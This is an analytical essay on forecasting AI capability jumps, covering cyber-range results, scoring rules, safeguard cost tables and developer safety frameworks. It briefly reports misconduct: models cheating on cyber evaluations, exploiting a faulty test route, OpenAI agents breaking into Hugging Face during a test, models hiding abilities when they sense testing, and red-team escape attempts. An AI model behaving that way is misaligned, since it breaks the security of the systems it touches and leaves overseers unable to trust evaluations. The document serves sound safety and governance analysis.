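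The two scales measure different things, as Naam partly concedes. METR times skilled people who may be new to the problem, and an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster. The choice of an 80% success threshold also matters greatly for mixed work. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably a couple of hours, many times the 80% figure. A forecaster can therefore be right about benchmarks but badly wrong about the work those benchmarks are meant to represent. It is safest to grade *AI 2027* separately on each measure.

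### How each view reads the record

Proponents of strong emergence can fairly say that nobody publicly predicted the month in which models would beat ARC-AGI-3 or FrontierMath Tier 4, and that smooth indices would hide such events anyway. The record gives much less support to the claim that the underlying changes were sharp. Neither test has a series of finer scores that stays flat and then jumps, and the three ARC-AGI-3 results are close to a straight line in log-odds. The largest identifiable break, at DeepSeek and elsewhere, followed a change in training method rather than models reaching a certain scale.

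The mirage view explains the shape of the gains well. Pass-or-fail scoring, small tests and problems of similar difficulty can account for a good part of the two most dramatic rises, and Epoch AI's forecast for September 2026 was almost exactly right. The view's claim that progress is predictable holds up less well. AISI had to shorten its estimated doubling time by 40%, reasoning models more than doubled the slope of the ECI, and METR's staff were surprised by what they found at Anthropic. Progress in all three cases may have been smooth, but it was faster than people had forecast.

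A middle-ground view best fits the DeepSeek comparison and the elevenfold rise in agent use at OpenAI, but results are easier to fit to a view that allows a different cause for each one. The WeirdML results are harder to explain. If reasoning models brought a real and general change, it should eventually appear in WeirdML scores too. A longer series of scores that stayed on the earlier trend would suggest that the gains were confined to the kinds of task developers had trained for.

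## Forecasting one capability under each view: a worked example

Explaining a past release is easier than forecasting a number for the next one. "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's computer network, is a good test of how each view handles forecasting. The UK's AISI built it to measure what models can do. The forecasts in this section are illustrations, not anyone's published predictions. They were worked out with the results already known, and a real forecaster in March 2026 might well have chosen other assumptions.

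### The test and its results

The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take an expert about 20 hours. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the steps as checkpoints in a largely sequential path. Each attempt therefore has one score for how many steps the model completed and another for whether it finished the attack.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview each had 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April and was the first model to finish, in 3 of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

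Scores depend heavily on the token limit. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score. AISI gave some older models only five attempts at the full budget, and stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million tokens. A single trend line through all these results would mix gains from better models with gains from bigger budgets.

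The simulated network also had no active defenders, and AISI gave the models access to it from the start. A completion therefore doesn't measure how models would do against a well-defended company.

Suppose that in March 2026 a forecaster has the results for Opus 4.6 and its predecessors, and wants to predict how often Anthropic's next leading model will complete all 32 steps within 100 million tokens.

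### The mirage forecast: extend the success rate per step

For someone who holds the mirage view, the 16 completed steps are more informative than the absence of any full completion. The simplest assumption is that all the steps are equally hard and independent, and that an attempt ends at the first step the model can't do. If p is the per-step success rate, the model completes at least k steps with probability p^k. Adding these probabilities gives the average:

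average steps = p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p)

An average of 16 implies a p of about 0.953. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then p³², or about 22%.

Extrapolating to the next model also requires an estimate for an earlier one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got about as far as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), puts GLM-5.2's average at 11 steps. If Opus 4.5 also averaged 11, its per-step success rate, p, was about 0.922, and the failure rate per step fell by about two-fifths between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, from about 7.8% to 4.7%.

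Another drop of two-fifths would take it to 2.8%. The next model would then average about 21 steps and finish 40% of its attempts.

The forecaster can't calculate a statistical margin of error from only two models, so has to use judgement. If the next model's failure rate is 4.5%, hardly an improvement, it will finish 23% of attempts. If the rate falls to 1.5%, it will finish 62%. A reasonable forecast would be 40%, with a range of 23% to 62%. Luck widens the range further, so the forecaster should expect between one and seven completions in ten attempts.

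Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of ten attempts, so this forecast would have done well on both measures. But the forecast's range was wide enough to cover most of the possible results, and ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's completion rate precisely, since three completions are compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 65%.

The same caution applies to the newer checkpoint. Under the equal-steps assumption, 3 completions in 10 imply a p of 0.963, and 6 in 10 imply 0.984. The corresponding drop in the per-step failure rate, from 3.7% to 1.6%, could be due to chance. If both versions had a true completion rate of 45%, the second would beat the first by three or more completions about one time in eight.

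#### Are the steps equally hard?

An average of 16 steps could mean a completion rate of zero, if every attempt stops after step 16, or 50%, if half the attempts finish and the rest fail at the first step. So the 22% figure for Opus 4.6 depends on the equal-steps assumption as much as on the data.

If the true rate were 22%, all ten attempts would fail about 9% of the time. That result alone isn't unusual enough to reject the assumption, but two other models also finished less often than their averages imply. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested one of them, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

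| Model | Average steps | Completion rate if steps are equal | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Under the equal-steps assumption, the three models together would have finished about nine of their 30 attempts, but they finished only four. If the implied rates were exactly right, a total that low would happen about 2% of the time. The evidence is weaker than the 2% figure suggests, because each average comes from only ten attempts and is uncertain. Still, the equal-steps assumption probably makes models look closer to finishing than they are.

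One hard step could explain the shortfall. Suppose a model gets step 17 right only 10% of the time and every other step right 99% of the time. It will average about 16 steps, just as Opus 4.6 did, but finish only 7.3% of its attempts. The probability of ten failures in a row would then be almost one half.

The hard step also changes the forecast. If the next model improves from 99% to 99.9% on each of the other 31 steps, its completion rate rises only to about 10%. If it instead improves only on step 17, from 10% to 90%, the rate rises to 66%. A forecaster who knows only the average can't tell that there is a hard step, let alone which kind of improvement to expect.

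AISI's data contains some sign of such a step. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI warns that such a stall doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't keep a long plan going. If long plans are the problem, the success rate falls as the attempt goes on, and the equal-steps formula again overestimates the completion rate.

Measuring each step separately would fix this. AISI could start a model at step 17, with the first 16 already done, and count how often it completes that step. A forecaster could then multiply 32 measured rates instead of assuming the same rate for every step, and would see where a small gain might have a large effect.

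### The strong-emergence forecast: count earlier surprises

A proponent of strong emergence would object that this calculation assumes what it needs to show. Before March 2026 no model had completed the range, so there was no curve of completions to extend. The number of steps a weaker model completes may not help predict when a stronger one will complete the steps that stopped the weaker one. AISI similarly cautions that its doubling times for shorter cyber tasks don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

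This forecaster can still use a base rate. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance that the next trial will succeed after k successes in n trials:

chance of success next time = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule starts by treating every possible success rate q, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. It then averages those rates, giving more weight to the ones that fit the record better:

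∫ q · q^k(1 − q)^(n−k) dq ÷ ∫ q^k(1 − q)^(n−k) dq = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

This means adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The estimate then never reaches zero, no matter how many failures there are, which suits the view that nobody can rule out an ability appearing in the next model.

AISI's chart of the range includes eight models from before Mythos Preview, and none of them finished it. The rule gives the next model a 1 in 10 chance of finishing at least once, or 1 in 8 without the two models that AISI stopped at 10 million tokens. The forecaster could instead count the 40 attempts that earlier models made with the full budget. That gives a 1 in 42 chance that the next attempt finishes, and about a 20% chance that at least one of the next ten does.

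All these figures are calculated as if the earlier trials were alike, which they weren't. GPT-4o's failure is very weak evidence about a much stronger model released almost two years later. The estimates are probably too low, but correcting them requires a trend in ability, and under the strong-emergence view there is no reliable trend for this purpose.

A broader base rate, taken from other tests that one generation couldn't complete, depends heavily on what counts as a surprise. Suppose the forecaster finds five such tests. If a surprise means completing the test at least once, and the next generation did that on two of them, Laplace's rule gives 3/7, or 43%. If it means completing the test at least half the time, and that never happened, the estimate is 1/7, or 14%. If any clear rise in partial scores counts, and four tests showed one, the estimate is 5/7, or 71%.

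People could call each of these percentages "the chance of a jump", but they are answers to different questions. For The Last Ones, the question is whether the next model will finish at all, so the relevant percentage is 43%. A forecaster who doesn't define a jump beforehand can later choose whichever percentage looks best.

### The middle-ground forecast: two possible models

A forecaster who expects the kind of two-cluster results that Zhao and colleagues found would describe two possible models. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the next training run produces a model that completes 90% of its attempts. Otherwise, the model completes 5%. The average is

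0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5% = 30.5%

A single training run is unlikely to produce a model with a completion rate near 30.5%. In ten attempts, the strong model would usually finish nine or ten times, and the weak one at most once. The chance of three to six completions is about 1%. Someone who heard only the average would prepare for a moderately capable model, which this forecaster considers unlikely.

Besides luck in training, a single hard step would produce two clusters if models either learn that step or don't. A model that gets each of the other 31 steps right 99.7% of the time will finish about 91% of its attempts once it can reliably do the hard one.

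A forecast in this form is cheap to update once the model exists. If the first attempt succeeds, the probability that this is the strong model rises from 30% to 89%:

0.3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.305 ≈ 0.89

If the first attempt fails, the probability drops to about 4%. Before training, though, the forecaster needs a basis for the 30%, such as many small training runs or a measurement of the hard step in earlier models. Nobody has published either for The Last Ones.

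Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, almost exactly the average of 30.5%. This result counts against this forecast, which gave three completions a very low probability. The later results, three completions for GPT-5.5 and six for the newer checkpoint, also fall in the gap between the clusters. The checkpoint is a further problem because it is a later version of the same model, so a luckier start to pretraining is unlikely to explain any improvement. AISI notes that abilities can jump between versions of one model, without a new release.

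These results count against the particular numbers but not against every middle-ground view. A middle-ground forecaster who had expected the stronger model to finish 50% of its attempts instead of 90% would have been much more accurate. Someone who believes that ability rises smoothly and only usefulness has a threshold would have used the mirage forecast, then asked what completion rate makes a model worth using.

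### The forecasts side by side

| View | Form of forecast | Number | Early sign | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | A completion rate with a range | 40% of attempts (23% to 62%) | The average number of steps rises from model to model | The average rises as forecast, but the completion rate falls well outside the range |
| Strong-emergence | The chance that the next model finishes at all | 10%, or 43% from the broader base rate | None before the first completion | Forecasters repeatedly predict first completions from step counts, using rules they fixed beforehand |
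| Middle-ground | Two possible models, with the odds of each | 30% chance of a 90% rate; otherwise 5% | A model gets past the step where others stalled, or succeeds on its first attempt | Completion rates fall between the two clusters |

The mirage forecaster expects a result somewhere in the middle, while the middle-ground forecaster expects one most likely outside it. This disagreement is easy to miss if you compare only the headline numbers, 40% and 30.5%.

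### Scoring forecasts made in advance

To compare the views fairly, their supporters would have to register forecasts before the next model appears and then score them by a fixed rule. The Brier score works for this as well as for a model's own answers. For a yes-or-no question, it is

Brier score = (f − o)²

where f is the probability the forecaster stated, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

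q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

This is lowest when f equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they really believe.

Suppose the three forecasters had registered predictions about whether Mythos Preview would finish at least once in its ten attempts in April, and whether it would finish between two and seven times. Both happened. The mirage forecaster's probabilities in the table come from treating completion rates of 23%, 40% and 62% as equally likely.

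| Forecast | At least one completion | Brier score | Two to seven completions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | 97% | 0.001 | 82% | 0.03 |
| Strong-emergence, from the eight earlier models | 10% | 0.81 | 10% at most | 0.81 or more |
| Middle-ground | 58% | 0.18 | 8% | 0.85 |

The mirage forecast scores much better than the others on both questions. The middle-ground forecast does fairly well on one and very poorly on the other, so the choice of question can determine which view looks worse. The base rate matters too. With a base rate of 43% instead of 10%, the strong-emergence forecaster would have scored 0.33 on the first question.

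This shouldn't count as a win for the mirage view, because the assumptions behind all three forecasts were made after the results. The test also suited the mirage forecaster, because AISI had built it with steps that anyone could count.

One test would settle very little, even if the forecasts were made honestly in advance. Suppose the true chance of each event is 60%, and one forecaster always says 60% while another says 40%. The better forecaster's score is better by only 0.04 a question on average, and is still worse on four questions in ten. About a hundred independent questions would be needed to distinguish that lead clearly from luck. Ten attempts by one model on one range don't count as ten independent questions, because they all depend on the same model and steps.

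#### A real forecast that failed

AISI has since made a real prediction to compare with these invented ones. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a harder test, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the test in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

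A prediction needs a probability before anyone can give it a Brier score. AISI's score is 0.81 if it was 90% sure that the test would hold, and 0.36 if it was only 60% sure. Without the probability, outsiders can't tell a confident mistake from a reasonable forecast that turned out wrong.

These results look much more like the middle-ground forecaster's two clusters than the results on The Last Ones did. But a jump from no completions to all of them doesn't require an equally abrupt change in ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports gains over GPT-5.6 Sol that were large but far from all-or-nothing on sets of many tasks. Average success rose from 27% to 59% on one set, and from 17% to 39% on the hard problems in another.

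The result on Zero Energy would have been hard to forecast even with Irregular's figures. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route, so nobody could list the steps in advance and measure a success rate for each. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI also saw the Astra models carry out original security research on their own, which it had not seen models do before. This may be a new ability in the strong-emergence sense, or it may have been growing for several generations without a test that required it.

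A flaw in the test complicates the scoring. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines, so they solved an easier test than AISI had meant to build. Whether this result counts against AISI's prediction or voids the question depends on rules that should have been set beforehand.

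A registered question about The Last Ones would need similar rules. It should specify the model and checkpoint, the number of attempts and the token budget, since a model that fails at 100 million tokens might succeed at 200 million. It should also define a valid completion, because a model that reaches the last step by exploiting a fault in the test hasn't shown the ability being forecast. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

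## What each view means for testing, safety margins and release decisions

A developer planning its next model has to decide how often to test the model, how far to keep its capabilities below the level considered dangerous, and whether to build safeguards against an ability that no model has yet shown. The three views lead to different plans, and each plan fails in a different way if the view behind it is wrong.

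### The three plans and how they can fail

If the strong-emergence view is right, a dangerous ability could appear between one test and the next, so a developer should test a model often during training. It should also pay people to look for abilities that nobody has listed, keep a wide safety margin below any capability level it considers dangerous, and release each new model to a small group of users first. If abilities instead improve smoothly, the developer could have got the same warnings from a trend line with less money and time.

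Frequent testing can also make the tests worse. Anthropic used to test its models every three months. In its log of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some tests left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, and that one round finished three days late while staff improved it. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A weak test every three months may well miss an ability that a careful test every six months would find.

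Someone who holds the mirage view would spend the money on finer tests instead. They would measure partial progress in several generations of models, extend the trend, and set a date by which each safeguard must be ready. But finer tests can be hard to build for dangerous abilities. CSET describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. Developing and running such trials took until almost a year after GPT-4's release, and there is no obvious continuous measure that would predict when models will start to help.

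The safeguards come too late if the mirage view is wrong, and they can also be late if progress is smooth but faster than expected. Suppose a developer needs a safeguard by the time models can complete cyber tasks four times as long as today's. At AISI's first estimate of one doubling every eight months, the developer has 16 months. At the revised estimate of 4.7 months, the developer has a little over nine. A safeguard that takes a year to build would be ready in time under the first estimate but more than two months late under the second.

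A middle-ground planner would forecast a range, or the odds of separate outcomes, and watch for precursors. They would also repeat tests on several checkpoints and again after post-training, since a new method can bring out abilities that the base model didn't show. Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, testing ten checkpoints gives about a 40% chance of at least one. Precursors can also give false comfort, because a precursor for one ability may stay flat while a different ability appears.

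### When early safeguards pay

Suppose a developer must decide, before training its next model, whether to build safeguards against one dangerous ability. If it builds them and the ability doesn't appear, it loses $20 million in engineering costs and blocked legitimate work. If it waits and the ability does appear, the delay and expected harm cost $180 million. These invented figures leave out the cost of safeguards that turn out to be necessary, because the developer pays for those either way.

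| | The ability appears | The ability doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | $0 | $20 million |
| Wait | $180 million | $0 |

If p is the probability that the ability appears, waiting has an expected cost of 180p and building now has one of 20(1 − p). The two are equal when

p = 20/(20 + 180) = 10%

More generally, let E be the loss from building a safeguard too early and L the loss from building it too late. Early preparation is worthwhile when p, the chance that the ability appears, is greater than E/(E + L). This can be true even when the ability is unlikely. If L is 99 times E, for example, any chance above 1% justifies preparing early.

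The forecasts for The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, show when the choice of view changes the decision. The mirage forecaster gave the next model a 97% chance of finishing the attack at least once, the middle-ground forecaster gave it 58%, and the strong-emergence forecaster who used the record of eight earlier models gave it 10%. If early safeguards cost $20 million, the break-even point is 1% and all three would build them now. At $120 million, the break-even point rises to 40% and only the strong-emergence forecaster would wait.

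The view with the widest recommended margins also has the lowest probability estimate. Its defenders would explain this by saying that results from much weaker models are a poor guide to the next one, so the developer should act on the highest probability it can't rule out instead of on its best estimate.

#### Imperfect safeguards and useful warnings

The simple table assumes that early safeguards work perfectly and that a developer who waits gets no warning. Let s be the share of the late cost that early safeguards would prevent, and w the share that the developer would prevent anyway by waiting, testing and reacting in time. Building now then costs (1 − p)E + p(1 − s)L on average, and waiting costs p(1 − w)L. Early preparation pays when

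p > E / (E + (s − w)L)

If w is as large as s, it never pays.

| Situation (E = $20 million, L = $180 million) | s | w | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards work fully; no warning | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Safeguards fit the ability poorly; no warning | 25% | 0% | 31% |
| Safeguards work fully; tests usually give enough warning | 100% | 80% | 36% |

Supporters of the mirage view expect w to be high, because finer tests should show the ability coming, while supporters of strong emergence expect it to be close to zero. A warning counts towards w only if it comes early enough for the developer to finish the work. For an ability that nobody has named, s is also likely to be low, since engineers don't know what they have to stop. This is a good reason to prefer general protections, such as isolating a model from the internet, over safeguards for one imagined ability.

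The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this trade-off an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

Wide margins also have drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Safeguards can also stop security staff from finding and fixing flaws, so a margin against misuse may leave some systems easier to attack. A developer that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead, and Anthropic has changed its rules because of this argument.

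### Anthropic's triggers and buffers

In its early rules, Anthropic measured growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as additional computing power. For example, a developer that uses three times the compute with methods three times as efficient increases its effective compute ninefold.

Under the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic had to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, as well as every three months. The tests were supposed to give a warning when a model had a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin.

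The fourfold interval between tests is smaller than the sixfold safety margin. If the danger begins at 60 units of effective compute, the test should give a warning from 10 units onwards. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below 10 units and finds nothing, then tests again just below 40, still short of 60. If it tested only after every eightfold increase, the next test would come at almost 80, after the danger had begun.

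Frequent tests suit the strong-emergence view, but the sixfold compute buffer depends on the mirage view, because testers have to know what an approaching ability looks like at a sixth of the compute. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to show this buffer, since its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and considered the risk minimal while abilities improved more smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The longest lead that Snell and colleagues achieved with fine-tuning was 4.3 times, on an exam, which is less than the buffer requires.

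#### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. The latest version found, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), took effect in July. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

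The earlier commitment was less firm than it looked. Holden Karnofsky notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now publishes goals it doesn't treat as hard commitments, along with a Risk Report every three to six months. At the recent industry pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, scores would rise about seven points in the six months that can pass between reports, slightly more than the gap between DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1.

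Anthropic still names the abilities that call for stronger protection, including help with biological weapons and the automation of research. But it says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. This fits a middle-ground view because it allows for both good forecasts and surprises, but it also relies much more on the judgement of whoever assesses the argument.

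Judging whether the threshold for automated AI research has been crossed depends heavily on measurement. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast as before, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic, but the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to establish whether the speed-up has reached twofold.

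In February 2026, Anthropic had run into a similar problem with an older research threshold. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to rely on that judgement alone. These reports also provide a safety margin, though not one that can be expressed as a multiple of compute.

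### OpenAI's rules and the case of Astra

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI also planned to run tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. A tenfold increase would have triggered three rounds of tests on the way, compared with one under Anthropic's fourfold rule.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bases testing on planned deployments, although OpenAI can also choose to test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts justify it. The company tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

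In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

These rules mostly assume a middle-ground view. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, but treats every result as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to use the same model. It also starts work on safeguards when a crossing looks likely, without waiting for a formal decision. But it tracks an ability this closely only if it can measure the ability and describe a plausible route from it to severe harm. The rules therefore offer much less protection against an ability that nobody has thought of.

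#### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

GPT-6 Astra tested the rules when OpenAI said, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), that it could not rule out the model being Critical. The company based this on expert assessments and on tests from the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

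The final decision came 25 days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model. Astra had achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. But a perfect score gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, and OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and while attempting it Astra used two flaws that were previously unknown. In expert-led assessments, the model also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system.

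OpenAI took precautions before it had established that Astra was Critical. In terms of the decision table, this makes sense if it considered adding safeguards too late far worse than adding them too early. But the precautions don't show that the rules gave an early forecast. OpenAI learned of the problem by testing an existing model, after some of the development that the Critical rule covers had taken place. A company that wants Critical safeguards ready before training has to predict whether a model will cross the Critical threshold, or prepare the safeguards for every model.

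The case also isn't a clean test of the framework, because OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. In July, during a cyber evaluation, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, announced on 18 August, was partly a response to the break-in.

OpenAI was behind schedule in updating its safety framework. In 2025, it expected to do this before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, two weeks before it named Astra Critical.

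OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with defenders to follow through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Part of the burden of such a wide safety margin falls on users. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

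### Forecasts and margins in the EU code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to making forecasts a routine duty. It is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, developers that sign define levels of risk and estimate when a model will pass the highest level their models have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and have to explain their assumptions.

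They also run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a certain time or amount of training compute. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to include a safety margin for things like later gains in ability, tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The chapter doesn't set the size of the margin.

This is a middle-ground approach, with ranges for what developers can forecast and margins for what they can't. The attention to past accuracy is especially useful, because a developer whose prediction failed, as AISI's did about Zero Energy, should have to widen its next margin. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices align with the code, but still uses the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

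### Limits tied to perplexity

In an OpenAI post of November 2026, Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for passing them is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought.

Of these rules, a limit on loss fits the strong-emergence view best, because developers would stop at a chosen loss without having to predict what new abilities might lie beyond it. They could apply the limit during training, before they have a finished model to test. If a developer doubles the efficiency of its methods, it can train a better model without exceeding a cap on compute, but the improvement in pretraining would still appear in the loss. thezvi quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, who prefers perplexity to compute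 for this reason.

Because loss is relatively predictable, developers could also estimate when they would reach a limit. At the rate that Cotra and colleagues measured for OpenAI in 2026, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. A limit that seemed distant could therefore become urgent soon after a change in training methods.

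#### What would escape the limit

A limit on perplexity would miss most gains from post-training. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model, would have counted as equally capable. The limit would also miss gains from better software around a model, such as the harness that helped raise Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. These gaps are presumably one reason Pachocki wants other measurements too. Without them, a developer that reached the limit could keep making its model more capable through post-training.

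Differences between tokenizers would also make a common limit on loss per token unfair. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 760, but one company splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their losses per token are 0.76 and about 0.58. If companies had to stop when loss per token fell below 0.70, only the second would have to stop. A developer could also switch to longer tokens to keep its loss per token above the limit. Measuring loss in bits per byte would solve this problem, but developers would still need to agree on a test text that nobody had trained on.

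#### How other developers answered

Microsoft has done the most in response. It has reported a comparable score for its own model and committed to sharing its pretraining progress on a common test set. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for such limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs.

Anthropic has not published a figure. According to thezvi, it has said that it prefers capability tests but hasn't named a specific alternative. He also thinks securities law could make publication difficult, because Anthropic has recently sold shares to the public and is in a quiet period until 14 December. The lack of a figure is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic opposes the idea.

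No developer could comply with the proposal yet. Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he didn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A common limit could in principle solve Anthropic's problem with pausing alone, but only if each company can check that the others have stopped.

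### Measures that make sense on all three views

People who disagree about jumps in capability can still agree on much of the practical work. The easiest step is to keep better records of tests. If a developer makes many attempts at each task and records how far each attempt got, a mirage forecaster has a trend to extend. A middle-ground forecaster could use the same records to check whether results fall into clusters, and a strong-emergence forecaster could use them to count past surprises more reliably.

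Developers should also repeat these tests after post-training and with the best available tools. On the mirage view, a new method may start a new curve, and on the other two it may bring out an ability nobody expected. Results will need more careful interpretation as models improve. Pachocki expects future models to become more aware that they are being tested, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. If OpenAI can't overcome such behaviour, its framework allows it to use a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability instead of the test result.

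General protections are worth having early because they don't depend on a correct forecast. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now believes frontier training should take place without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the isolated systems. If an ability appears suddenly, the protection is already in place, and if abilities improve smoothly, OpenAI has only spent some extra effort on work it would have had to do later anyway.

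Releasing a model in stages lets the developer compare its forecast with evidence from each stage, and limits the harm if the forecast was wrong. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. These reviews help only if the company is willing to stop a release because of them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.
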